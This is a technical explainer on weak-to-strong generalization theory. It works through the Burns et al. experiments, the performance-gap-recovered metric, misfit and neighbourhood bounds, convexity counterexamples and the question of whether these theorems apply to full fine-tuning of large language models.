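# Weak-to-strong generalization theory and the full fine-tuning of large models

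## What is weak-to-strong training, and what do its theories assume?

When a capable pretrained model learns a task from a less capable model's answers, it often becomes more accurate than that model. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization, and researchers study it mainly because it bears on how people could supervise future AI systems. Developers currently shape language models through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone who cannot follow a million lines of generated code can still label it safe or unsafe, but some of those labels will be wrong, and it is unclear what a model more capable than its labeller would learn from them.

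Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the question testable by using a small language model in place of the human labeller. Their OpenAI paper first posed the problem in its current form, and most theorists working on it since then have tried to explain the paper's results.

### The experiment

In the experiment, the researchers split a dataset with correct labels into two halves. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on one half, which means that they continue its training on examples of the task. They then run it on the other half, keep its predictions as weak labels, and fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tune the larger pretrained model on correct labels. Its accuracy then is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the model can do the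 task with correct supervision.

The split matters because a model usually does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones, so weak labels from the supervisor's own half would contain fewer mistakes than its labels on new examples. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half. They used 22 language datasets, converted each into yes-or-no questions, and balanced the answers so that guessing scores 50%. The weak labels on these tasks were probabilities, such as 0.7 when the supervisor leaned towards yes. They also ran the procedure on chess puzzles and on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

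To compare results across tasks, the paper introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. PGR is very sensitive to measurement error when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is also 50%, but a one-point error in the student's score would change it to zero or 100%. Theorems in this field mostly bound the gain, which is the supervisor's error minus the student's, and a guaranteed gain can't be converted into a PGR without measuring the ceiling.

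The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every pairing of models. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. The students still fell well short of their ceilings, and the shortfall varied greatly between language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

It is not obvious why the student should improve on its supervisor, because training rewards it for matching the weak labels, including the mistakes. A student that matched them perfectly on new inputs would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues suggested that a strong pretrained model already has good internal features for many tasks, so the weak labels only need to identify the right task.

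### Features, functions and errors

A language model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns that list into an answer. Linear probing trains only a new linear output layer, so it can only reweight features that pretraining has already produced. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and therefore the features too. On a subset of the language tasks, with correct labels, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72% from linear probes on the strong model's final features and 82% from full fine-tuning.

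The function class is the set of input-output functions that a training procedure can choose from. For example, if a representation has two features, a and b, a linear probe can pick only functions of the form w₁a + w₂b. This class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two members is also a member, since the average has the same form. A task is realizable if the class contains the correct answer, as it does when that answer is 3a − b. The class does not contain the product ab, because no choice of weights can express it, though a model that could change its features might learn to compute ab as a new one.

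The choice of student class can determine whether the student improves on its supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, and so gain nothing, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. In the paper's experiments, the student was a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning. This student could not fit the rule exactly, and it corrected some of the rule's mistakes.

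The student's misfit is the error that remains when it tries to match the weak labels. In the film-review experiment, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews to which it gave a label. The student disagreed with the rule on 12% of them and with the true labels on only 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student disagreed with it on 29%, but the student's own error was slightly higher than the rule's, at 35%. (The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.) A large misfit can therefore come with no gain. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of student and supervisor is right wherever they disagree, so misfit is the share of labels the student corrects plus the share it spoils, while gain is the first minus the second. A theory that ties gain to misfit has to rule out most of the spoiling. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying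 the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do so for squared error by assuming convexity and realizability.

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of mistakes. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. In one version they flipped labels at random. In another they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, which is a systematic error because it is predictable from the input. Students trained on the random flips often kept improving throughout training, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. Students trained on the systematic flips began to copy the mistakes much sooner.

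Lang and colleagues point out that when the supervisor is a trained model or a rule, it gives each input a fixed label, right or wrong, with no outside source of noise. Some function of the input therefore predicts all of the supervisor's errors, but the student may not be able to find that function with the features it has. An error looks like noise to the student if it depends on something those features barely capture. Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization need the supervisor's errors to be at least partly of this kind.

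### Four families of theory

Misfit theories treat fine-tuning as a search for the function nearest to the supervisor's. In Charikar and colleagues' version, the student keeps a fixed representation and picks, from a convex class, the function with the smallest average squared distance to the supervisor's. This distance is called the misfit. If the class contains the true task, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount. The supervisor can be any function.

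Neighbourhood theories, also known as expansion theories, make assumptions about the inputs. Lang and colleagues assign each input a set of neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a review, and assume that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. A student that gives most inputs the same answer as their neighbours cannot copy a wrong label without also getting correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which raises its training error. The result holds for any function class, including a network whose weights are all trained, although Lang and colleagues used linear classifiers on frozen SentenceBERT features in their experiments.

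In linear and random-feature theories, the supervisor and the student are both linear models on top of fixed features, so their errors can be calculated explicitly. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the supervisor's errors to random noise in the labels it learned from. They give the example of two models that identify a car's brand, the supervisor from the overall design and the student from the logo. Mistakes that come from design features are nearly independent of the logo, so a student with enough examples averages them out. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) leave out the noise, and the supervisor errs only because its network is too narrow. In their setting, the gain comes from stopping the student's training early, and a student that trains for long enough ends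 up as a copy of its supervisor.

Feature-learning theories let training change what the student extracts from its input. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a student that projects its input onto a single direction and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Pretraining starts that direction near the correct one. Fine-tuning then rotates it, and the student improves early before reaching a plateau whose level depends on the supervisor's bias. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) pairs a linear supervisor with a small nonlinear convolutional network on synthetic data made of signal and noise. When data are plentiful, the student again improves early in training, but further training degrades the gain. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a weaker notion of surpassing the supervisor. In its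 main theorem, the student learns the feature for the supervised task and keeps its pretrained features for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor lacks. The theorem does not show that the student's error in the supervised task's feature falls below the supervisor's.

The table compares what the proofs require. "I.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) means that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same distribution.

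| Family | Convex function class | Fixed representation | Realizability | Condition on the supervisor's errors | I.i.d. data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes; a second theorem needs it only approximately | No | One distribution throughout; i.i.d. samples in the second theorem |
| Neighbourhood (Lang and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes: wrongly labelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours, and fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong | No: labelled and unlabelled inputs may differ |
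| Linear and random-feature (Dong and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette) | Automatic, since linear classes are convex | Yes | Approximately | Yes: errors come from label noise (Dong) or limited width (Oliveira) | Yes in Dong; Oliveira uses the whole distribution instead of a sample |
| Feature-learning (Yao and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes: bounded bias, and a supervisor clearly better than chance | Yes: a fresh example at every step |

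No family of theories needs all five assumptions in their strict form. Dong and colleagues come closest, but they assume only that both models' features represent the task with little error relative to the label noise. The misfit theorem makes strong assumptions about the student and none about the supervisor's errors. The neighbourhood theorem does the reverse, so it looks like the natural candidate for full fine-tuning.

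A theory with fewer entries in the table is not necessarily more general, because each proof has further conditions that the table leaves out. Lang and colleagues assume a student that treats neighbouring inputs alike, which ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee. Oliveira and Paquette assume a well-chosen stopping time, and Yao and colleagues assume a student that starts close enough to the target. Apart from the neighbourhood theory, which deals with classification, the theories in the table also use squared error. Burns and colleagues instead fine-tuned with cross-entropy, a loss that compares probabilities. Because of these differences, applying the theorems to experiments is an extrapolation even when the features are frozen.

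### What full fine-tuning changes

Training a linear probe searches over weighted sums of fixed features, while full fine-tuning searches over every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. This larger class is generally not convex, because usually no single network of the same size computes the average of two networks' outputs. Its size makes realizability more plausible, as the ten-point advantage over linear probes suggests, but it also lets the student reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. If the class contains the supervisor's own function, that function is the best fit to the weak labels, so the misfit is zero and a bound based on misfit does not guarantee any improvement.

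Dong and colleagues argue that the change is smaller than it looks. They rely on earlier findings that fine-tuning stays approximately in the "kernel regime", where the weights move so little that the model's output is nearly linear in the change. Writing θ for the change in the weights and ∇f for the sensitivity of the output to each weight before fine-tuning,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; 0) + ∇f(x; 0) · θ

In this approximation, full fine-tuning is a linear probe with the sensitivities as its fixed features, and the reachable functions again form a convex set. The gap between 72% and 82% is consistent with this argument, because those probes used only the model's final features, and there are far more sensitivities than final features. The gap does mean that a theory with the final features as its fixed representation leaves out something full fine-tuning uses.

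Outside the kernel regime, the result also depends on the path of training. A linear probe trained with squared error on enough data has one best fit to the weak labels, and training to completion reaches it from any starting point. For such a probe, the path matters only if training stops early, as in Oliveira and Paquette's model, and even then a formula gives the student's weights at every moment. A large network can fit the same finite set of labels in many ways that differ on new inputs, and which one it reaches depends on the pretrained weights, the step size, the amount of data and when training stops. Burns and colleagues expected unlimited weakly labelled data to lead to perfect imitation, and they attributed their gains partly to training on limited data for only a few passes.

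The model of Yao and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. The supervisor, student and true task all have the same form and differ only in direction, so the function that best fits the weak labels is the supervisor itself. Any gain over the supervisor therefore has to be explained by where training starts and which way it moves, not by which functions the student can express. If the student starts in a random direction and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension, it makes essentially no progress towards the target, even when every label is correct.

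## What does convexity do for the theory, and what is lost without it?

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues puts a lower bound on the gain, and its proof depends on convexity. Let T be the true task, W the weak supervisor's function and S the function that the student ends up with. The distance d between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs. The theorem states that

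d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

The gain is at least as large as the misfit, d(S, W). Measuring the misfit requires no correct labels, so the theorem could guarantee a gain on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

For this to hold, the student's set of functions must be convex and contain T, and S must be the member of the set closest to W. (The second version of the theorem relaxes the last two conditions at the cost of extra error terms.)

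### How the proof works

The proof treats the student as the projection of the supervisor's function onto the set of functions the student can reach. The projection is the function in that set closest to the supervisor's.

The next step is to write the supervisor's mistake, T − W, as the sum of T − S and S − W, and then to square it and average over inputs:

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2c, where c is the average of (T − S)(S − W)

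This identity holds for any three functions, and rearranging it gives a gain equal to the misfit plus 2c. The theorem therefore holds exactly when the cross term c is zero or positive, which the rest of the proof shows.

To find the sign, take a small step from the student towards the truth. The function S + t(T − S), with t between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of S and T. Both belong to the student's set, so convexity guarantees that the average does too. Its distance from the supervisor is

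d(S, W) + 2tc + t² d(S, T)

Since S is the closest member of the set, this can't be smaller than d(S, W), so 2tc + t² d(S, T) is at least zero. Dividing by t gives 2c + t d(S, T) ≥ 0. This holds however small t is, so c can't be negative.

If c were negative, a short step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not be the best fit to the weak labels. When the student can use every linear function of its features, a step away from the truth also stays in the set, so t can be negative too. Then c is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

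The argument only requires the student's set to contain a short stretch of the line from S towards T, a condition that a non-convex set could also meet. A large model might meet it near its pretrained weights, if the functions reachable there form a nearly convex set.

### A counterexample with two inputs

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, so a function is a pair of outputs, and error is the sum of the squared differences rather than their average. If the true function is (0, 0) and the supervisor's is (1, 1), the supervisor's error is 2.

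Let the student's class contain only two functions, the truth (0, 0) and an alternative (2, 1). Their squared distances from the supervisor are 2 and 1, so the student picks (2, 1). Its misfit is 1, and the theorem would bound its true error by 2 − 1 = 1. Its actual error is 4 + 1 = 5, two and a half times the supervisor's. The class contains the truth and the student has found the best fit to the weak labels, so the only assumption that fails is convexity. The cross term is −2 and is doubled in the identity, which still holds because 5 + 1 − 4 = 2.

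Moving one tenth of the way from (2, 1) to the truth gives (1.8, 0.9), whose misfit to the supervisor is only 0.65. That function would fit the weak labels better than (2, 1) does, but the class doesn't include it. If the class contained the whole segment between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the best fit would be (1.2, 0.6). Its misfit would be 0.2 and its true error 1.8, which add up to the supervisor's error of 2.

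The guarantee applies to the total error over both inputs, not to the error on each one. On the first input the student moves from 1 to 1.2, further from the truth, and on the second it moves from 1 to 0.6. Convexity rules out the bad student at (2, 1), but the improvement is only a tenth of the supervisor's error.

The student can still do well without convexity. If the two available functions are (0, 0) and (2, 3), for example, it picks the truth. The theory no longer guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor, but it still limits how much worse the student can get. As long as the class contains the truth, the best fit to the weak labels is at least as close to the supervisor as the truth is. Charikar and colleagues show that the square roots of these distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the student's error is at most four times the supervisor's.

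### Why a network's functions do not form a convex set

A single network can average the outputs of two networks by running them side by side, but it must be about twice as wide as either. A network of the original size usually can't compute the average. For example, a network with one input x and one hidden ReLU unit outputs a·max(0, wx + b) + c, where a, b, c and w are its parameters, so its graph has at most one bend. Such a network can compute max(0, x), which bends at 0, or max(0, x − 1), which bends at 1, but it can't compute their average, which bends at both places.

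Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions a feedforward network can compute is never convex. This holds for a fixed architecture of any size with at least one hidden layer and any of the common activation functions. Their proof uses the set's centres, which are the members from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the set. The number of linearly independent centres is at most the number of weights. In a convex set every member is a centre, so a convex set of network functions would contain only finitely many linearly independent functions. But changing the offsets in the first layer shifts a function sideways, and unless the activation is a polynomial, these shifts produce infinitely many linearly independent functions.

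Petersen and colleagues show that the set is not even nearly convex for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. However large a distance we choose, the average of some two networks' outputs is farther than that from every function in the set. Scaling helps to explain this, because multiplying a network's output by 100 gives another function in the set. If some average misses the set by a small amount, the average of the scaled-up functions misses it by 100 times as much. This explanation relies on outputs that can grow without limit, so it matters less for a classifier whose outputs are probabilities.

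The closest function may not exist either. A network with a continuous activation can approximate a sudden jump more and more closely as its weights grow, but it never reproduces the jump exactly. If the supervisor's function contained such a jump, a student trained to fit it could need larger and larger weights and never reach a best fit, so no actual model would be the projection of the supervisor. In practice, fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps, and the resulting model need not be close to the best fit in the whole set.

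These results don't settle what happens to a language model. They cover plain feedforward networks, while language models also contain attention and normalisation layers. They describe everything a network could compute under any weights, and fine-tuning reaches only a small part of that.

A network large enough to approximate every function would avoid the problem, because the set of all functions is convex. But its misfit could shrink towards zero, and the guaranteed gain would shrink with it.

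### The authors' own non-convex test

Charikar and colleagues tested one kind of non-convex class on synthetic regression tasks with eight random numbers as input. The supervisor was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer network. Both had learned 16 features from ten earlier tasks, and the researchers then froze those features. In the main experiment, each model learned a new task by fitting a linear map from its features to the answer. For the non-convex test, the researchers applied tanh, ReLU or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) after the linear map. The misfit still tracked the gain closely with all three.

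The result suggests that the relation between misfit and gain can hold without convexity, but it has little bearing on full fine-tuning because the student learned only a linear map on 16 fixed features. The non-convexity was also mild, at least for tanh and the sigmoid, since applying the inverse of either function to the outputs turns the class back into the set of linear functions. No such transformation is known for the functions reachable by training every weight of a large network.

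### Mixing several strong models

On yes-or-no tasks, even linear probing usually falls outside the theorem, because a sigmoid turns the probe's score into a probability and the resulting set of probes is not convex. Suppose one probe switches from "no" to "yes" when a feature passes −5 and another switches when it passes 5. The average of their probabilities stays near 50% in between, and no single probe has such a plateau. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) first extends the theorem to other losses, then replaces the single student with a mixture to address the missing convexity.

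The extension uses Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes squared error. Each one comes from a strictly convex curve ψ:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

This is the height of the curve at x above the tangent drawn at y. Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives (x − y)². Choosing the negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the second probability. Bregman divergences obey the same kind of identity as squared distance:

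D(T, W) = D(T, S) + D(S, W) + (T − S)(ψ′(S) − ψ′(W))

After averaging over inputs, the small step towards the truth again shows that the last term is not negative. For a convex class that contains the truth, this gives

KL(T, S) ≤ KL(T, W) − KL(S, W)

The theorem doesn't cover a student trained with ordinary cross-entropy, even if its class is convex. Cross-entropy training minimises KL(W, S), where W is the weak label and S is the student's prediction, but the student in the theorem minimises KL(S, W). The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(W, S) heavily penalises the student for ruling out an answer that the supervisor considers possible, while KL(S, W) heavily penalises it for considering an answer that the supervisor has ruled out.

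*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to KL divergence. It keeps the convexity assumption on the grounds that practitioners often tune only the last linear layer. That justifies convexity for the layer's raw scores, but not for the probabilities a sigmoid produces from them.

To do without a convex class, Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student be a weighted average of k models from the class:

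S(x) = λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x), where the weights λ are positive and add up to 1

In the two-input example, mixing 40% of (0, 0) with 60% of (2, 1) gives (1.2, 0.6), the student that the theorem requires. The set of all mixtures of models is convex by construction, so the misfit theorem applies to it. But the best mixture might combine an enormous number of models, so the proof draws k of them at random, in proportion to their weights, and shows that the average of some such draw is close enough to the full mixture. The misfit inequality then holds up to an error proportional to 1/√k.

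The theorem doesn't require linear probes, so in principle the k models could be complete networks. Using many probes takes little extra computation because they all share one frozen representation, and the paper's experiments used 100 of them. Under full fine-tuning, the same method would require training 100 copies of the large model together so that their averaged output fits the weak labels. Halving the error term takes four times as many copies. Ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to k = 1, where the error term is largest and may exceed the misfit.

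Using the mixture brings several other conditions. The class must still contain the true task. Its members must not become too confident, because the proof requires the average of 1/p to be finite, where p is the lowest probability that any model in the class gives to an answer. A penalty on large weights can enforce this. Training must also get close to the best mixture, although the reversed objective is non-convex even for probes, for which ordinary cross-entropy training is convex. The guarantee covers the mixture's loss, not its accuracy, and any single model in the mixture may do worse than the supervisor.

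### Averaging over possible supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that assumes neither convexity nor realizability. They treat the supervisor and the student as random, since repeating the experiment with new training data would produce a different supervisor and a different student. For a given student S, let M be the average prediction of all the supervisors that might have produced it, each weighted by its probability given S. The paper calls M the "posterior mean" teacher.

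For squared error, the argument starts from the usual split of an average squared distance into a bias and a variance. With S held fixed, and averaging over the supervisors that could have led to it,

average of (T − W)² = (T − M)² + variance of W

average of (S − W)² = (S − M)² + variance of W

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the variance. Expanding what remains, and averaging over inputs and students, gives

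gain = misfit + 2 × average of (T − S)(S − M)

This is the identity from the first proof, with M in place of W in the cross term. Charikar and colleagues used convexity to show that the cross term is not negative. Xu and colleagues limit its size instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term can reduce the gain by at most

ε = 2 √(student's true error) × √(average squared distance between S and M)

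The expected gain is therefore at least the misfit minus ε.

This inequality holds for any student and any supervisor, however they were trained, including students that are worse than their supervisors. In the two-input counterexample there is only one possible supervisor, so M is W. Then ε is 2 × √5 × √1, or about 4.5, and the bound on the student's error is 2 − 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The actual error of 5 satisfies the bound, but the bound does not help show an improvement. With a single fixed supervisor, the inequality guarantees a gain only if the student's true error is less than a quarter of the misfit, which nobody can check without correct labels.

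The theory therefore replaces convexity with the condition that the trained student's predictions must be close to M. If they match M exactly, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Suppose the truth is (0, 0) and the supervisor is equally likely to be (1, 1) or (1, −1). A student that ends up at (1, 0) in both cases matches the average supervisor. Its error is 1 and the supervisor's is 2, because the student keeps the mistake that the supervisors share but removes the one that varies between them.

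Xu and colleagues prove that a student approaches M in one worked example. The supervisor is a linear function of d inputs, with random weights that each have variance B. The student has a very wide, fixed random first layer and learns only the second layer, from n examples, where n is smaller than d. As the student's width grows faster than d, ε goes to zero and the misfit falls towards B(1 − n/d), so the gain is still positive in the limit.

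This example doesn't show what happens without convexity, because the student is linear in its trained weights and its class is convex. The student's gain also has a rather special source. The training inputs cover only n of the d directions, and the student copies the supervisor along those and predicts roughly zero along the others. Zero is close to the average supervisor's prediction there, because the theorem keeps the overall size of the average weights bounded while d grows. If the true task is the average supervisor's function, a model that always predicted zero would eventually beat both the student and the supervisor.

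For cross-entropy, Xu and colleagues only conjecture that larger students also approach the corresponding average. The order of the arguments is also a problem here. Their inequality for the usual test loss contains the reversed misfit, KL(S, W). A second inequality contains the misfit that ordinary training minimises, but it measures the student's error as KL(S, T). When the correct answer is a definite yes or no, this error is infinite for any student that is not completely certain, so the inequality gives no information.

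No one has shown that a fully fine-tuned language model meets the condition, and ordinary training gives little reason to expect it. The student sees labels from one supervisor and has no information about what others would have said. If the student is flexible enough and has enough labels to identify its own supervisor almost exactly, M is nearly the same as W, and the student can match M only by copying its supervisor.

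Matching M is sufficient for a gain but not necessary, because a student can also improve by correcting mistakes in M. If every likely supervisor makes the same mistake, M contains it, and a student that uses its pretrained knowledge to correct part of it moves away from M and towards the truth. The cross term is then positive and the gain exceeds the misfit, yet the bound penalizes the distance from M. Matching M therefore leaves out the correction of systematic errors, which matters most if the supervisors are people with shared blind spots.

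Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models, using the combined predictions of several weak supervisors as a stand-in for M. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than those trained on a single supervisor's labels. This result supports averaging supervisors when several are available, but it doesn't measure how close a student with one supervisor comes to its own M.

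## What if the student can represent its supervisor's mistakes?

A student that can represent the true task (realizability) may or may not be able to represent its supervisor's function, including the mistakes. The misfit theorem is most useful when the student's function class contains the true function but not the supervisor's. With full fine-tuning, the class likely contains both, or comes close.

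### When the best fit is a copy

If the student's function class contains the supervisor's function, a student that finds the exact best fit to the weak labels copies the supervisor on every input. Misfit and gain are then both zero, and the misfit theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than the supervisor. The copying argument doesn't require convexity or realizability, and it applies to classification as well as squared error.

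A student that nearly copies its supervisor can't improve on it much. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the student's misfit is 0.0004, the triangle inequality for square roots of distances implies that the student's error is at least (0.2 − 0.02)² = 0.0324, a reduction of at most 19%. On a yes-or-no task, the student's gain in accuracy can't exceed the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the supervisor.

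A large network can often come close to copying a small one. In a plain feedforward network, setting the extra connections to zero leaves a narrower network inside the wider one. Normalisation layers complicate this construction in language models, but the supervisors and students that Burns and colleagues used shared the same general architecture and differed mainly in size.

Since the students did improve on their supervisors, something must have kept them from fitting the supervisors' labels as closely as possible. Burns and colleagues attribute this partly to limited data and brief training, but neither is enough to explain the improvement, because a student can also disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is right on 80% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on a random 10%, the student replaces correct labels with wrong ones on 8% of all inputs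 and corrects mistakes on only 2%.

A gain also requires a preference for functions closer to the truth. This preference can come from the pretrained weights, how the training algorithm moves through the class, or a penalty added to the objective. A penalty can produce a gain even with unlimited data, because it changes which function is the best fit.

### How much the guarantee loses with limited data

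The second theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers a student that sees only n weak labels and whose class contains the truth only approximately. With probability at least 1 − δ,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

Here ε is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in the class, and C measures the complexity of the class. The O(·) notation hides constant factors. The theorem still requires a convex class and a fixed representation, and it also requires bounded outputs.

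The fourth roots come from taking a square root twice. With n labels, the misfit on the sample can differ from the misfit on all inputs by an amount proportional to √(C/n). This limits the squared distance between the trained student and the student that fits best on all inputs. The proof then uses the triangle inequality to relate that distance to the true error, which requires the second square root.

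These terms are large at realistic sizes. For a linear output layer on 4,096 features, trained on 10,000 weak labels, C/n is 0.41 if we use the number of parameters as a crude measure of C. With all hidden constants set to one, this contributes the fourth root of 0.41, or about 0.8. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, squared error can't exceed 1. A guaranteed gain would therefore require a misfit above 0.8, and a student that far from a reasonably accurate supervisor would be useless. The other terms are smaller. An ε of 0.01 adds 0.1, and a 5% chance of failure adds about 0.13.

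The same calculation gives about 18 for a billion trainable weights. Reducing the complexity term to 0.1 would take about 41 million labels for the linear layer and ten trillion for the billion weights.

The second figure is only an illustration, since the theorem doesn't cover full fine-tuning. Parameter count may also greatly overstate the complexity that matters, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and reaches only some of the functions a network can compute. But to use this fact, a proof would need a measure of the functions that training reaches. The theorem instead bounds the worst case over the whole class, which is very bad for a network that can memorise 10,000 arbitrary labels.

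The error terms also matter in the paper's own experiments. Charikar and colleagues trained linear layers on MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, using labels from much smaller transformers. In one case on a solubility dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's error was 1.39, so the error terms must account for at least 2.28. The difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit cannot be negative if the class contains the truth and the student is the exact best fit, because a negative value means the truth fits the weak labels better than the student does. On another dataset, which measured how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error and the supervisor's error minus the misfit differed by only 0.04 to 0.17.

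A larger class can lower ε by including a function closer to the true one, but it also raises C and tends to reduce the misfit. The theorem doesn't show which effect dominates for a language model.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer, for students of many sizes. Larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors, even though they were trained to imitate the supervisor and the researchers did not stop training early. If capacity to copy were what mattered, larger students should have reproduced more of those errors. The decline in agreement was strongest on inputs that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when the researchers measured agreement with cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

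All the students still copied some mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two models share errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied its mistakes on at least 10% of inputs, or a third of the supervisor's errors.

On yes-or-no tasks, a student that agrees less often with its supervisor's mistakes is necessarily more accurate on those inputs, so the drop in agreement isn't separate evidence of a gain. In chess the two can differ, because a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one. The drop in agreement still helps distinguish between the possible explanations.

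The largest students had the most capacity and copied least, which counts against the idea that the students improved because they lacked the capacity to copy. Difficult optimisation may also explain the improvement. Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that student networks often fail to match their teachers even when they have enough capacity. Burns and colleagues and Lang and colleagues both cite this finding, and Lang and colleagues add that Stanton and colleagues attribute it partly to problems in training the student. But a general failure to fit would reduce agreement with correct labels as well as wrong ones, and agreement fell mainly on the wrong ones. Limited data has the same weakness as an explanation, unless the mistakes are also harder to learn than the correct labels.

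Pretraining could create that difference. A larger model may have features that make the true task easy to learn and the small model's mistakes hard to learn. The experiments with artificial errors fit this account, because students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate. But they don't establish it, because model size and pretraining compute increased together across the students compared. An experiment that varied capacity while holding the pretrained features fixed would separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining.

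The preference might also be weaker or even reversed with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their models were not pretrained to imitate small language models, while future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A typical human mistake could then be as easy to learn as the correct answer.

### Mistakes that are costly to copy

In the neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues, a supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy for a student that treats neighbouring inputs alike. The theory covers both "pseudolabel correction", which is improvement on inputs that the supervisor labelled, and "coverage expansion", which is good performance on inputs where the supervisor gave no answer. Only correction applies to the experiments of Burns and colleagues, because their supervisor labelled every example.

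The central quantity is the expansion c, which measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the mislabelled ones. The condition covers every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled inputs for which some student in the class answers each input correctly and gives all its neighbours the same answer. For each such set, the share of mislabelled inputs with a neighbour in the set must exceed c times the set's share of the correctly labelled inputs.

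Suppose the supervisor mislabels 100 of 1,000 negative film reviews, and c is 0.8. Suppose also that the student always gives neighbouring reviews the same answer, and gets 855 (95%) of the 900 correctly labelled reviews right. At least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabelled reviews are neighbours of those 855, so the student gets them right too. It is then wrong on 45 of the correctly labelled reviews and at most 24 of the mislabelled ones, which makes at most 69 errors, compared with the supervisor's 100.

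The theorem replaces the 95%, which nobody can measure without correct labels, with a guaranteed 75%. Writing α for the supervisor's error rate on one class, such as negative reviews, it states that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × (share of inputs where the student is inconsistent)

This holds if disagreement and inconsistency are not too common. Another version allows the student to be inconsistent with a few neighbours of every input, but it requires a stronger condition on how the neighbourhoods connect.

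This bound rises as the student disagrees more with its supervisor, whereas the bound of Charikar and colleagues falls as the misfit grows. In the misfit theorem, convexity and realizability ensure that the student's disagreements help overall. Here the neighbourhoods already guarantee a certain number of corrections, and any further disagreement might be harmful. Neither theorem therefore implies that students should disagree with their supervisors as much as possible.

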